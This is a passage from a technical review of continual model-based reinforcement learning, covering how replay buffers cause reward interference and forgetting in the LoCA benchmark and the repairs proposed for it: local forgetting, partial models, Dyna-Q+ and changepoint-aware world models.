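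The usual argument about buffer size understates the harm of discarding old samples. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an agent that estimates a single changed quantity from old and new samples. If a share ρ of the samples is outdated and the quantity has changed by M, the outdated samples add ρ²M² to the expected squared error. At T1, M is 3, so a buffer with equal numbers of old and new samples has a squared error of 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, equivalent to a prediction that is too high by 1.5. In their analysis, the drawback of keeping only recent samples is that fewer samples give a noisier estimate. The LoCA rewards have no noise, so discarding the old samples would always be best for T1 alone. Discarding them does harm at T2, where the agent collects no new samples during Phase 2 and the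 old ones are still correct.

### Mapping the predicted rewards

An experimenter can distinguish interference from forgetting by freezing the agent after each phase and plotting the reward that its model predicts across the state space. The procedure depends on the environment:

- On Mountain Car, Wan and colleagues plotted position against velocity and coloured each point by the highest reward that the model predicted for any action.
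- On MiniGrid, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues put the agent in each cell facing each of the four directions and recorded the predicted reward for moving forward. They then added up the four predictions for each cell, so the correct value for a cell is a sum over directions and can differ from the reward for a single move.
- On Reacher, both teams plotted the predicted reward against the agent's position in the image.

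The map from Phase 1 should show rewards of 4 at T1 and 2 at T2. If it doesn't, the model had not learned task A correctly, and its later errors may have nothing to do with the change. The map from the end of Phase 2 can then narrow down the cause:

| Predicted reward at T1 | Predicted reward at T2 | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | About 2 | Planner or predicted dynamics |
| Well above 1 | About 2 | Interference |
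| About 1 | Far from 2 | Forgetting |
| Well above 1 | Far from 2 | Both |

The experimenter should also check whether the model predicts rewards in places that have none. A planner that searches for the highest return may send the agent to one of those places.

When DreamerV2 kept its buffer, the 2022 maps showed too high a prediction at T1 after both Phase 2 and Phase 3, which suggests interference. When the buffer was cleared, the map showed forgetting. PlaNet's maps were similar, with incorrect predictions in Phase 2 whether or not the agent kept its buffer. Wan and colleagues drew the DreamerV2 maps from one randomly chosen run and report that other runs and settings looked similar.

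The two faults can occur together. Alver and colleagues mapped the predictions of a Dreamer agent whose buffer could hold all its training experience, and found them wrong at both T1 and T2. A large buffer therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's predictions stay accurate at T2.

A reward map shows only part of the model. The agent could predict the reward at T2 correctly but have forgotten how to get there, and the map would look normal. An error on the map also doesn't prove that the reward model caused the failure, since the same agent could have a faulty planner. A more direct check would replace the predicted rewards with the true ones and let the agent plan again. If it then went to T2, that would show that errors in the reward model had caused the failure.

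### Deep Dyna-Q on Mountain Car

Wan and colleagues used deep Dyna-Q to look for a buffer size that would avoid both faults. They kept the kind of planning buffer that had worked for adaptive linear Dyna and gave it room for 3 million states, so the agent could still update values far from the T1-zone. A separate learning buffer stored the transitions that trained the model. Neural networks predicted the next state, the reward, whether the episode would end, and the value of each action. Each action had its own networks, so training on one action couldn't disturb the predictions for another.

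The researchers tried learning buffers of 300,000 and 3 million transitions, and two ways of drawing training samples from them. One sampled uniformly from the whole buffer. The other drew half of each batch uniformly and half only from transitions that had led to a reward. They combined these choices with several learning rates and three levels of exploration.

No combination restored near-optimal behaviour in Phase 2, though the one with the larger buffer and the extra rewarded samples came closest. The same algorithm did better when the researchers trained it on task B with starts across the whole state space, so the problem was not simply that the networks couldn't learn task B.

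The reward map for the best setting showed that the model was forgetting T2's reward. After Phase 1, the model predicted a reward in one region around T2. By the end of Phase 2, that region had split into two smaller patches. The values still looked roughly correct, but the car no longer took the best route. The researchers add that with more training in Phase 2, the model forgot T2's reward completely.

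Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Phase 2 twice as long and a model that shared its networks between actions. The best FIFO buffer held 4.5 million transitions, enough for both phases, and the agent still failed to adapt. Alver and colleagues found that a deep Dyna-Q agent with a buffer of this size predicted the wrong reward at T2.

Mountain Car and Reacher therefore tend to produce different errors even when the buffer keeps everything. One likely reason is how often the agent collects the new reward. Suppose that on Mountain Car the agent reaches T1 10,000 times in Phase 1, and that reaching T1 from inside the T1-zone takes 10 steps. The agent then needs more than 20,000 new rewards to bring the prediction at T1 below 2, which would take about 200,000 of the 1.5 million steps in Phase 2. Interference would then fade quickly, leaving more time for the model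 to forget T2.

### Brief adaptation on MiniGrid

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues observed both stages in their MiniGrid experiments, where they ran deep Dyna-Q with FIFO buffers of 25,600 to 1.8 million samples. With the two largest buffers (900,000 and 1.8 million samples), the agent came close to the optimal return early in Phase 2, but its performance got worse as training continued. None of the FIFO buffers produced lasting adaptation.

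The researchers attribute the early success to the mixture of samples in the buffer at that point. It still contained experience from all over the grid, but new rewards at T1 already far outnumbered the old ones. MiniGrid has only 256 states, so the Phase 1 samples covered the whole environment thoroughly.

They attribute the later decline to the buffer dropping its Phase 1 samples. The phase lengths allow a check on this explanation, since Phase 1 lasted 300,000 steps and Phase 2 lasted 1.5 million:

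| Buffer size | Phase 1 samples start to disappear | Last Phase 1 sample disappears |
|---:|---|---|
| 25,600 | During Phase 1 | 25,600 steps into Phase 2 |
| 300,000 | At the start of Phase 2 | 300,000 steps into Phase 2 |
| 900,000 | 600,000 steps into Phase 2 | 900,000 steps into Phase 2 |
| 1,800,000 | Not before the end of Phase 2 | Not before the end of Phase 2 |

The explanation fits the buffer of 900,000 samples, which contained nothing from Phase 1 for the last 600,000 steps. It also fits the reward map for the buffer of 300,000 samples, where the predictions were accurate after Phase 1 but not after Phase 2. But it cannot fully explain the decline with 1.8 million samples, because that buffer had room for both phases. The share of Phase 1 samples in it did fall, from 100% to about 17%.

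### Forgetting when the buffer drops nothing

Alver and colleagues describe a problem that could explain this. Deep agents normally train on batches drawn uniformly from the buffer, so each kind of experience appears in proportion to how common it is there. In Phase 2, transitions with a reward of 1 become increasingly common, which skews the model towards predicting them. The researchers call this the proper model update challenge and argue that it would remain even if the agent solved the interference-forgetting dilemma.

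In principle, a network with enough capacity and training could fit the common and the rare samples equally well, since T1 and T2 are different places and their rewards don't conflict. But when training is limited, rare samples contribute little to the total error, so the network can reduce that error more by improving its predictions in the T1-zone, even if its prediction at T2 gets worse.

The Mountain Car illustration suggests why drawing extra rewarded samples wasn't enough. Most of the extra samples come from T1. In Phase 1, 5,000 of the 15,000 rewarded samples come from T2, or one in three. At 10 steps per episode, a Phase 2 of 1.5 million steps adds 150,000 rewarded samples, all from T1, which reduces T2's share to 5,000 out of 165,000, or about 3%. Wan and colleagues used batches of 32, so if half of each batch comes from rewarded transitions, the average number of T2 samples falls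 from about five per batch to about one in every two batches.

Drawing equal numbers of samples from T1, T2 and the rest of the environment would correct the imbalance but not the interference, because the T1 samples would still include the old rewards. Alver and colleagues combine equal sampling with deleting the outdated samples at T1 and updating separate parts of the model, so their results don't show how much harm the sampling bias does by itself.

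Reservoir sampling, a standard method in continual learning, doesn't solve the problem either. It gives every sample the agent has ever collected the same chance of being in the buffer. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tried it with deep Dyna-Q on Mountain Car, and the agent failed to adapt in Phase 2. They suggest that the buffer has both faults because it keeps some of the old rewards at T1 while samples from the T1-zone gradually replace the rest. A reservoir has roughly the same mixture of samples as a buffer that keeps everything, so it saves memory but doesn't change the proportions that cause the problem.

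### Why the agent still has to forget something

Wan and colleagues conclude that progress depends on solving catastrophic forgetting. If a network could retain its predictions for T2 without rehearsing them, the agent could use a small buffer and discard the old rewards at T1. But a method that prevented all forgetting would also preserve the prediction of 4 at T1, so the agent would keep going there.

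*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* describes the wider difficulty in continual learning as the stability-plasticity dilemma, in which an agent has to learn from new experience without losing knowledge that may still be useful. The paper notes that an agent can appear stable by replaying all its past experience, but the storage this requires keeps growing. In the LoCA setup, replaying everything also makes the model less accurate, because some of the past experience no longer matches the environment.

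Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that completely preventing forgetting might even hurt in the LoCA setup. The agent has no signal of which task it is in, so it can't store both rewards for T1 and use the right one. The same position near T1 has a reward of 4 in old samples and 1 in new ones. Unless the agent finds some way to recognize which samples are out of date, even a larger network can only predict a compromise between the two rewards.

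The agent therefore has to forget selectively. The age of a sample is a poor guide to whether the agent should discard it, because the outdated samples from T1 and the valid samples from T2 both come from Phase 1. They differ in that the agent has newer samples from T1 but no newer ones from T2.

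## Repairing the agent's memory and model

Researchers have tested two ways of making an agent discard its old rewards at T1 but keep its other experience. Local forgetting (LoFo), which Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes which experience the replay buffer keeps. Partial models, which Alver and colleagues introduced in 2024, also divide the world model into parts that the agent can retrain separately. Deep Dyna-Q, PlaNet and Dreamer agents adapted with either method in environments where they failed without either.

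### Local forgetting

A LoFo buffer deletes old experience only near the places the agent is visiting now. When the delivery robot finds the fallen tree, the new record replaces an old one from the same junction. The robot's records of the south road stay in the buffer, however old they are, because the robot has recorded nothing new there.

The buffer needs a measure of how near two states are. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues train a neural network f that turns each state into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, so that states one action apart have similar embeddings. For each recorded state s, they take the state s′ that is one action away and a set of other states s̄ chosen at random. The network learns to minimize the sum, over all recorded states, of

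‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + (β − Σ ‖f(s) − f(s̄)‖²)²

The first term pulls neighbouring states together. It would be 0 if the network gave every state the same embedding, so the second term pushes random states away from s until their squared distances from s add up to about β. On Mountain Car, β is 10 and there are 128 random states for each s. If training meets this target, the typical distance between two random states is √(10/128) ≈ 0.28.

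The full procedure is as follows:

1. At the start of training, the agent acts at random and records what happens, for 25,000 steps on MiniGrid and 100,000 on Mountain Car and Reacher.
2. It trains f on these records and then freezes it.
3. For each new sample, it compares the embedding of the starting state with those of all the samples in the buffer. Samples within a distance D_local are neighbours. On Mountain Car, D_local is 0.005, or about 2% of the typical distance.
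4. If there are at least N_local neighbours, it deletes the oldest one.
5. It adds the new sample to the buffer.

The agent doesn't have to notice that anything has changed, because it replaces old samples wherever it goes.

On MiniGrid, D_local is small enough to separate all 256 states, so the buffer keeps up to N_local samples for each. The full buffer held about 25,600 samples, which implies that N_local was 100. (An appendix table lists it as 1, but the reported search covered only values from 50 to 150.) In Phase 2, the agent can visit at most 16 states, which account for 1,600 stored samples. If it visited them evenly, new samples would replace all the outdated ones within about 1,600 of the phase's 1.5 million steps.

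Local forgetting also limits the imbalance that builds up during Phase 2. Samples from the T1-zone fill at most one-sixteenth of the MiniGrid buffer, however long the agent stays there. In a FIFO buffer that keeps every sample, their share exceeds 80%.

### Sequences with erased rewards

PlaNet and DreamerV2 need a modified version because their world models are recurrent, meaning each latent state depends on the ones before it. These models train on sequences of consecutive steps, so deleting single steps would leave gaps.

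Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues therefore use two buffers. A trajectory buffer stores the agent's steps in order, and a state buffer holds the states where a training sequence can start. Only the state buffer follows the LoFo rule. To assemble a sequence, the agent picks a random state from the state buffer and reads the next N steps from the trajectory buffer.

When a state is removed from the state buffer, sequences can no longer start there, but those that start earlier can still pass through it. The agent therefore also erases the reward stored for that step. Training then ignores the reward prediction at that step but still uses the image and the action.

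Suppose a Phase 1 trip starts far from T1 and ends with rewards of 4. In Phase 2, new visits to T1 push the last states of the trip out of the state buffer and erase those rewards. The model can still learn the route to T1 from the rest of the trip, without learning the old reward.

The trajectory buffer doesn't have to grow forever, because the agent can delete a step once no sequence starting from a state in the state buffer includes it. Each starting state needs at most N steps, so B starting states need at most B × N steps.

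### Results with local forgetting

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues compared LoFo with FIFO buffers in four environments and averaged 10 runs in each. All the agents learned task A. In Phase 2, every agent with a LoFo buffer came close to the optimal return, but no agent with a FIFO buffer adapted in a lasting way.

| Environment | Agents | LoFo buffer | FIFO buffer that kept everything |
|---|---|---:|---:|
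| Mountain Car | Deep Dyna-Q | About 30,000 | 4.5 million |
| MiniGrid | Deep Dyna-Q | About 25,600 | 1.8 million |
| Reacher | PlaNet, DreamerV2 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reacher, moving targets | DreamerV2 | Not stated | Not stated |

The LoFo buffers were about 150 times smaller on Mountain Car and 70 times smaller on MiniGrid. Their success depended on which samples they kept, not just on their small size, since a FIFO buffer of 25,600 samples failed on MiniGrid.

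The reward maps also improved. On Reacher, DreamerV2 with LoFo predicted a reward of about 1 at T1 at the end of Phase 2, compared with about 2.5 with a large FIFO buffer, and it did not forget T2. Deep Dyna-Q's maps were accurate after both phases on Mountain Car and MiniGrid.

On Mountain Car, the researchers also tried a handmade distance based on position x and velocity v:

√((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + 150(vᵢ − vⱼ)²)

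The learned distance worked as well as this one, so at least in a simple environment, an agent can learn a suitable distance without being told which variables matter.

The results depend on the settings. On MiniGrid, storing more samples per state improved performance in Phase 2. This may be because the deletion rule ignores which action the agent took, so a very small limit could leave no samples of some actions. On MiniGrid and on Reacher with moving targets, the agent adapted only when D_local was small. With a larger D_local, new samples from the T1-zone would probably replace samples from outside it.

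The best N_local was 1 on Mountain Car, 10 on Reacher and 2 with moving targets. The researchers found these values by searching in the test environments. An agent facing an unforeseen change would not have the benefit of such a search.

### Separate models for different rewards

With local forgetting, the whole agent still shares one world model. Alver and colleagues instead divide the state space according to reward and give each part its own data and its own partial model. The agent works out the division itself:

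1. It acts at random to collect samples.
2. It trains an embedding with the same kind of loss, but pulls together states that have similar rewards instead of states one action apart.
3. It groups the samples with a standard clustering method, which also determines how many partial models to use.
4. It trains a classifier to assign each state and reward to a cluster. To teach the classifier what an anomaly looks like, it adds copies of the samples with artificial rewards that it has never received.
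5. Until it detects an anomaly, it trains each partial model on an equal number of samples from the corresponding cluster.
6. When the classifier labels a reward anomalous, the agent finds the cluster nearest to that state and deletes its stored samples. From then on, it trains only that cluster's partial model, but still uses all the partial models to update its value function.

After detecting a change, the agent also collects new random samples and repeats the clustering, so that the new reward no longer counts as an anomaly.

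In the simple version, each cluster has its own complete model and buffer. The scalable version has a single buffer, with a list of the samples in each cluster, and a single network with several reward heads. A reward head is the part of the network that predicts the reward. After a change, the agent freezes the rest of the world model and retrains only the affected head, so learning the new reward at T1 can't change the prediction at T2.

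In every run, the agents found three clusters: T1, T2 and everywhere else. Compared with an unmodified agent, the simple version took three times as much memory and time, and the version with reward heads took about the same amount.

Deep Dyna-Q adapted with both versions on Mountain Car and MiniGrid. PlaNet and Dreamer adapted with separate reward heads on Reacher, and Dreamer also adapted when the targets moved. Alver and colleagues report that all these agents adapted much faster than agents with LoFo, but they show this only in learning curves and don't give the number of steps saved.

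MiniGrid suggests that this is because a LoFo buffer holds few samples of the reward at T1. T1 is in a corner, so the agent can enter it only from two adjacent cells while facing it, which are two of the 256 states. If a third of the samples from those states are forward moves, a LoFo buffer of 25,600 samples contains about 67 with the reward at T1, and only about one in three training batches of 128 includes any of them. An agent with partial models can draw whole batches from T1's cluster as soon as it has detected the change.

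Two details of the comparison are unclear. For Reacher, the settings table lists 25,000 random steps for learning LoFo's distance, but according to the text, the settings match those of the original study, which used 100,000. Deep Dyna-Q was run either 20 or 5 times, and the number of runs is equally unclear for the other agents. These discrepancies cast little doubt on the finding that both repairs worked, but they make it harder to judge how much the repairs differed in speed.

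### Noisy rewards

The original LoCA rewards have no noise, so a single reward of 1 at T1 is enough to reveal a change. Alver and colleagues made a harder version, LoCA1, which draws each reward from a normal distribution with the original reward as its mean and a spread of 0.5. As before, partial models adapted fastest, LoFo adapted more slowly, and the unmodified agents failed.

This amount of noise is not a serious obstacle to learning the new reward. If 0.5 is the standard deviation, the average of 10 rewards has a standard error of about 0.16, well below the difference of 1 between the rewards at T1 and T2 in task B.

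Noise in the rewards is more of a problem for detecting a change. In Phase 1, about one reward in 740 at T1 would fall below 2.5, halfway between the old average and the new one. A detector that reacts to single rewards could then delete good samples when nothing has changed. Alver and colleagues don't report how often this happened. A false alarm would do little lasting harm at a place the agent visits regularly, because the agent could soon collect new samples there.

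The noise can also obscure the score on Mountain Car, where every step adds some. Over a 100-step trip with a discount factor of 0.99, the standard deviation of the return would be about 3.3, but going to T2 instead of T1 raises the expected return by only about 0.37. If the evaluations include the noise, averaging 10 episodes in each of 20 runs would still leave a standard error of about 0.23. A single point on the learning curve would then be weak evidence, so readers would need to look at the whole curve.

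### Assumptions behind the two repairs

Both repairs begin with random exploration, which the LoCA setup makes easy by starting Phase 1 episodes all over the state space. If every Mountain Car episode started at the bottom of the valley, a randomly moving car would rarely reach the hilltop, and the agent would learn little about distances there. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues acknowledge that random behaviour may not cover more complex environments. Partial models also require exploration to find every kind of reward, because the agent would later mistake a reward it had missed for a change in the environment.

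LoFo also assumes that the distance between states stays the same. The agent learns this distance once, so it may be wrong for areas that open up later or after the dynamics change. Because LoFo treats the oldest nearby sample as the least useful, it discards experience that could become useful again when the dynamics return to an earlier state, as they do in the cases Yang and colleagues studied.

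Searching the buffer could become slow. On Mountain Car, checking each of 4.5 million new samples against as many as 30,000 stored ones takes up to 135 billion comparisons. The small buffer keeps this manageable, but a larger environment has more neighbourhoods to cover. Dividing each variable into 10 intervals gives 100 neighbourhoods for two variables and 10 billion for 10 variables. A faster way to find neighbours would shorten the search, but the buffer would still need enough samples to cover the environment.

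Partial models avoid this search, but they rely on reward being closely tied to location. The LoCA setup has two small rewarding regions with different rewards, and the agents' three clusters match this layout exactly. The same procedure could go wrong in environments where reward is less closely tied to location.

Suppose the delivery robot has two customers who each pay 4. The embedding groups states with similar rewards, so both customers could be in the same cluster. If one of them cuts her payment, the agent deletes its records of both. It then retrains their shared reward head on the new payment alone, and may expect the lower payment from the other customer too.

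A toll on an ordinary road could cause a worse problem. Before the toll is added, that road belongs to the cluster with a reward of 0, which covers nearly the whole town. The agent would clear the records for this entire cluster and retrain its reward head only on what it sees near the toll, so it might start to predict tolls everywhere. LoFo would replace only the records from that part of the road. Nobody appears to have run these two tests, but both problems follow from how the algorithm works.

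The partial-model algorithm also assumes an abrupt change. If a customer reduced her payment by 1% a day, each payment might differ too little to count as an anomaly. Once the agent has detected a change, the shared layers of its network stay frozen, so new experience can't improve them. LoFo has neither limitation. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) applies a similar detect-then-forget strategy to changes in dynamics.

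### Was the model the only problem?

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed the replay buffer but not the agents' planning methods. This restored near-optimal behaviour, which is stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the reward maps alone.

However, two of the three agents also use the buffer for planning. Deep Dyna-Q plans from states in its replay buffer, and DreamerV2 starts its imagined trajectories from stored experience. With a FIFO buffer, more and more of this planning starts inside the T1-zone during Phase 2. LoFo keeps the starting points spread across the state space, as the large planning buffer did for adaptive linear Dyna. These two agents could therefore have succeeded because of a better model, a wider spread of starting points for planning, or both.

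PlaNet provides clearer evidence because it plans from its current state and has no value network, so its success on Reacher must come from a better world model. The version of PlaNet with separate reward heads narrows the cause further, because only the affected head keeps learning after the agent detects the change. Updating that head was enough to send the arm to T2, so the planner needed only a correct reward prediction at T1 to find the new route.

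LoFo, like partial models, addresses interference, forgetting and unbalanced sampling at the same time. An experiment that deleted the outdated rewards but kept the ordinary sampling method would help separate their effects.

The distance to the targets matters too. On Reacher, they are only about 25 actions away on average. If T2 were 100 actions away, it would be beyond PlaNet's 50-step search, and even a perfect model would not help PlaNet find it. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues say DreamerV2's planning may also need changes for tasks that require looking further ahead.

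Deep Dyna-Q did pass on Mountain Car, where the trip takes 80 to 120 steps. It made five planning updates per step over the 3 million steps of Phase 2, which gave the new values time to spread. This shows that the planning method can work over a longer distance, but not that it can do so quickly.

MuZero would probably need its planner repaired as well, because LoFo deliberately keeps old records from outside the T1-zone, and these would include MuZero's outdated stored values. The studies of LoFo and partial models did not include MuZero.

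An agent can have an accurate reward model and still act badly. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), an agent learned several tasks in succession while replaying old experience. The researchers expected its reward head to forget, but in three runs it kept 99% to 106% of its ability to distinguish success from failure on an earlier task. The actor still forgot how to do the task. Replay protected the model because the old experience was still correct. In the LoCA setup, some old experience is no longer correct, so the model needs repair first, and the actor must then learn from the corrected model.

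### Newer ways to keep or revise a model

Many newer methods focus on preventing forgetting. *ARROW* (2026) adds a long-term buffer to DreamerV3. The usual FIFO buffer holds recent steps, and the long-term buffer keeps a random selection of all past experience. Each holds about 262,000 steps, and together they take half the space of DreamerV3's original buffer. The long-term buffer would help an agent remember T2 but would also preserve old rewards at T1.

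The averaging formula used earlier for interference gives a rough estimate of how ARROW would do on Reacher. With the phase lengths from the 2023 test of DreamerV2, an agent whose buffer keeps everything would predict a reward of 2.2 at T1. ARROW's long-term buffer would hold about the same mixture of rewards, but by the end of Phase 2 its FIFO buffer would contain only the new reward of 1. Sampling equally from both buffers would give a prediction of 1.6. That is still too high, but it is below T2's reward of 2, so the agent might choose the right target in many states. A LoCA test would be worth running, especially since reservoir sampling alone failed with deep Dyna-Q.

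Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, avoid the replay buffer altogether. Their Online Agent turns each state and action x into a long list of features φ(x), nearly all of them 0, and predicts the change in state as a weighted sum of these features. The weights W minimize the total squared error over everything the agent has experienced, plus a small penalty on large weights:

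W = (A + I/λ)⁻¹B, with A = Σ φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ and B = Σ φ(x)yᵀ

where y is the change in state that the agent observed, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent can add each new sample to the sums A and B and then discard it. Because so few features are active at once, it needs to recompute only a small part of W.

Liu and colleagues trained agents on six robot-arm tasks, one after another, and then measured their average success on all six. Every agent in this table planned 15 steps ahead with the same search method:

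| World model | Average success |
|---|---:|
| Online Agent | 72.9% |
| Neural network, retrained on all past data | 73.1% |
| Neural network with a random selection of 10,000 past samples | 61.8% |
| Neural network, trained on the current task only | 24.9% |

The Online Agent therefore remembered about as well as a network that kept all its data. But the experimenters gave every agent the correct reward function for each task, so none had to notice or learn a new reward. Every agent did well on each task while training on it, even the one that soon forgot earlier tasks. This fits the evidence from PlaNet that an agent that plans by search can adapt quickly to a changed reward once it has the right reward function.

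The same method would not by itself solve the problem at T1. If the agent had to learn the rewards by fitting all its experience equally well, it would average the old 4s with the new 1s, just as a neural network with a large buffer does. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) introduced the sparse features in *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online*, and they fit a Dyna agent's reward model in much the same way. That agent outperformed several versions with neural-network models on an ordinary Mountain Car task, where the rewards don't change.

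Combining sparse features with local forgetting could be useful. Since A and B are sums, subtracting an old sample's contribution would remove that sample from the model exactly, and the LoFo rule could determine which sample to subtract. The agent would have to go back to storing its samples, but it wouldn't have to retrain a network on them. So far, researchers have used this kind of model only with moderately sized lists of measurements, such as the 26 numbers that describe the robot-arm environment, and not with images.

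Another approach is to give the agent practice at adapting. In *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026) train a second network to produce small corrections to a world model from a few episodes in a new environment. Their environments differ in dynamics, the robot's body and reward. With only seconds of new data, the method adapted better than ordinary retraining. It requires a known family of environments to practise on, whereas a LoCA agent experiences only one environment before the change. Practice with many different reward cuts might teach an agent that a lower reward at T1 is no evidence about the reward at T2, but it would then be using knowledge about typical changes that the agents in the LoCA experiments did not have.

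## When the dynamics change instead of the reward

The tree that blocks the delivery robot's north road changes the dynamics of the town. The robot's old records of driving past that spot now give the wrong next state. The tree also changes distances. The customer was one move from the last junction and is now seven moves away, back past the depot and along the south road. A LoFo buffer uses fixed distances, so it would still treat the junction and the customer's location as neighbours.

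The robot has a different problem when the tree is cleared, because by then it drives south every day and its model still predicts that the north road is blocked. Nothing it observes on the south road contradicts that prediction, so more planning won't help. The robot has to drive north again to find out that the road is open.

Most experiments on changed dynamics let the agent keep training anywhere it can reach. Of the experiments below, only LoCA2 confines the agent to the changed region. The others measure how quickly an agent relearns from direct experience, not whether it can work out what a local change means for places it hasn't revisited.

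### Sutton's blocking and shortcut mazes

Sutton tested Dyna on both kinds of change in 1990. An agent moved up, down, left or right through a small grid maze. It received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and returned to the start each time it reached the goal. It made ten planning updates for every real move.

In the blocking task, a short path was open for the first 1,000 steps. Sutton then blocked it and opened a longer one. In the shortcut task, the agent had only a long path for the first 3,000 steps. Sutton then opened a shorter one and left the long path intact.

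Sutton compared Dyna-Q with Dyna-Q+, which has an incentive to try actions it hasn't tried for a long time. Both reliably found the new path in the blocking task after about 800 steps, but only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut in the shortcut task. An older version of Dyna, which stored its policy separately from its values, earned almost nothing after the block, so having a learned model was not enough to adapt, even in a small maze.

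An agent easily notices a blocked path because it is using that path. When a shortcut opens, plain Dyna-Q has the same problem as the robot after the tree is cleared, because its model still predicts a wall where the opening is.

Occasional random moves are unlikely to solve this. Suppose the opening is five moves away from the agent's usual route. If the agent moves at random 10% of the time, with four directions to choose from, the chance of making those five moves in a row is 0.025⁵, or about one in 100 million.

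Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus to the reward in each update:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + κ√n + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

where n is the number of steps since the agent last tried action A in state S, and κ sets the size of the bonus. With κ = 0.001, an action has a bonus of 0.01 after 100 steps and about 0.055 after 3,000. Because the bonus is part of the planning updates, it spreads back along the route to the neglected action, and the agent can plan a whole trip to check it. Sutton also let the agent plan with actions it had never tried, which the model at first assumed would have no effect.

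Because of the bonus, Dyna-Q+ kept checking old walls and earned slightly less than it could have during the first 3,000 steps of the shortcut task. Sutton expected it to do worse than plain Dyna-Q in the long run if nothing ever changed, and suggested that the agent might learn to adjust κ to how changeable its environment is. Dayan and Sejnowski's *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control* derives such bonuses from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty about the world, and compares this method with Dyna in mazes with movable barriers.

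Dyna-Q+ also learned the original paths faster, so its faster recovery is not always due to better adaptation. *Worksheet 9* (2019), from a university course, asks students to explain this faster initial learning. A likely explanation is that the bonus makes the agent search the maze more thoroughly from the start.

### Dreamer also misses a shortcut

Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, reports a similar contrast for DreamerV2. He compared it with PPO, a widely used model-free agent, and with WorldCloner, an agent that learns a world model made of symbolic rules. The agents trained in small grid worlds until they could reach the goal, and then the rules changed without warning:

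| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | Dreamer adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO |
| Harmless lava becomes harmful | Dreamer and WorldCloner adapted at the same time, and PPO never fully recovered |
| Harmful lava becomes safe, opening a shortcut | WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO, and Dreamer never found the shortcut |

The first two changes, like a blocked path, interfere with what the agent already does, while the third only creates an opportunity. Dreamer probably failed because its model still predicted harm from the lava, so the imagined trajectories trained the actor to avoid it. In a separate comparison of exploration methods, some found a lava shortcut and others never did.

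These results also compare a deep model-based agent with a deep model-free one, which the LoCA studies of PlaNet and DreamerV2 did not do. Dreamer adapted faster in two cases out of three, but each figure averages only three runs. The agents could also move through the whole grid after the change, so Dreamer's advantage could come from learning faster in general.

### Replaying unfamiliar experience

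In 2023, Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, traced slow adaptation in Dreamer agents to the way they sample their replay buffers. If an agent draws uniformly from a large buffer, new experience makes up only a small part of its training at first. Curious Replay keeps the old samples but gives each one a priority:

p = cβᵛ + (|L| + ε)^α

Here v is the number of times the agent has already trained on the sample, and L is the world model's loss on it, which measures how badly the model predicts the sample. The researchers set c to 10,000 and both β and α to 0.7, and ε is a small constant. The first term falls from 10,000 at v = 0 to about 282 at v = 10 and about 8 at v = 20. The agent therefore trains heavily on new samples and later returns mainly to those the model still predicts badly.

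In one test, an agent that sought out unfamiliar experiences explored an empty arena for 500,000 steps before a ball appeared. With Curious Replay, it made contact with the ball five times within 50,000 steps, more than six times faster than with uniform sampling. In another test, the researchers limited how far simulated bodies could move, then removed the limits after 500,000 steps. By step 750,000, DreamerV2 had an average return of 508 with Curious Replay and 121 without it.

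After both changes, the agent mostly had something new to learn, and much of its old experience was still correct. Curious Replay could have trouble with a change that makes old records false, because as the model learns the new outcome of an action, its loss on the outdated records rises, and so does their priority. Kauvar and colleagues note that Curious Replay is not designed for changes in reward such as those in LoCA. There, records of the old rewards at T1 could gain priority in the same way.

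### Detecting a change and discarding old experience

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* takes the opposite approach and deletes old experience once the agent detects a change. The experiments used DreamerV3 on Walker, a simulated two-legged figure that has to walk. They either doubled gravity or halved motor strength, and both changes affect the whole body wherever it is.

DreamerV3 predicts its next latent state before it receives the next observation, then estimates that state again using the observation. The gap between the two is one of its training losses, and it grows when the dynamics change. Every 100 frames, the detector measures how many standard deviations z the loss is above its recent average. It then updates a running total:

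S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5)

When S exceeds 8, the agent treats the dynamics as changed. If every reading were three standard deviations above average, S would grow by 2.5 each time and pass the threshold on the fourth reading, after 400 frames. In three runs with doubled gravity, the detector took 200 to 1,000 frames to respond and raised no false alarms beforehand. The recent average moves as the agent learns, so gradual improvement doesn't trigger the detector. A gradual change in the dynamics might not trigger it either, and the paper leaves that case for future work.

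After a change, the agent keeps its networks but limits its buffer to the newest 10,000 transitions, compared with about 150,000 before. The study compared this with an agent that changed nothing and with one that reset the parts of its world model that predict dynamics and rewards. The main comparison triggered each response at the known moment of change, so that differences in detection would not affect it. The table gives average returns over three runs:

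| Change | Frames since change | No response | Reset model | Discarded old experience |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding experience gave the fastest recovery, but after 30,000 frames it was hardly better than resetting the model. The agent did about as well on the gravity change with the detector in control. The study did not report a detector-controlled run for the weaker motors.

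It is less clear that outdated experience held back the agent that changed nothing. The paper says in one place that resetting the model replaced the step of discarding experience, and in another that the two agents differed only in whether they discarded the learned dynamics. If the reset agent kept its old buffer, it recovered despite the outdated data, so something in the old network must also have slowed learning.

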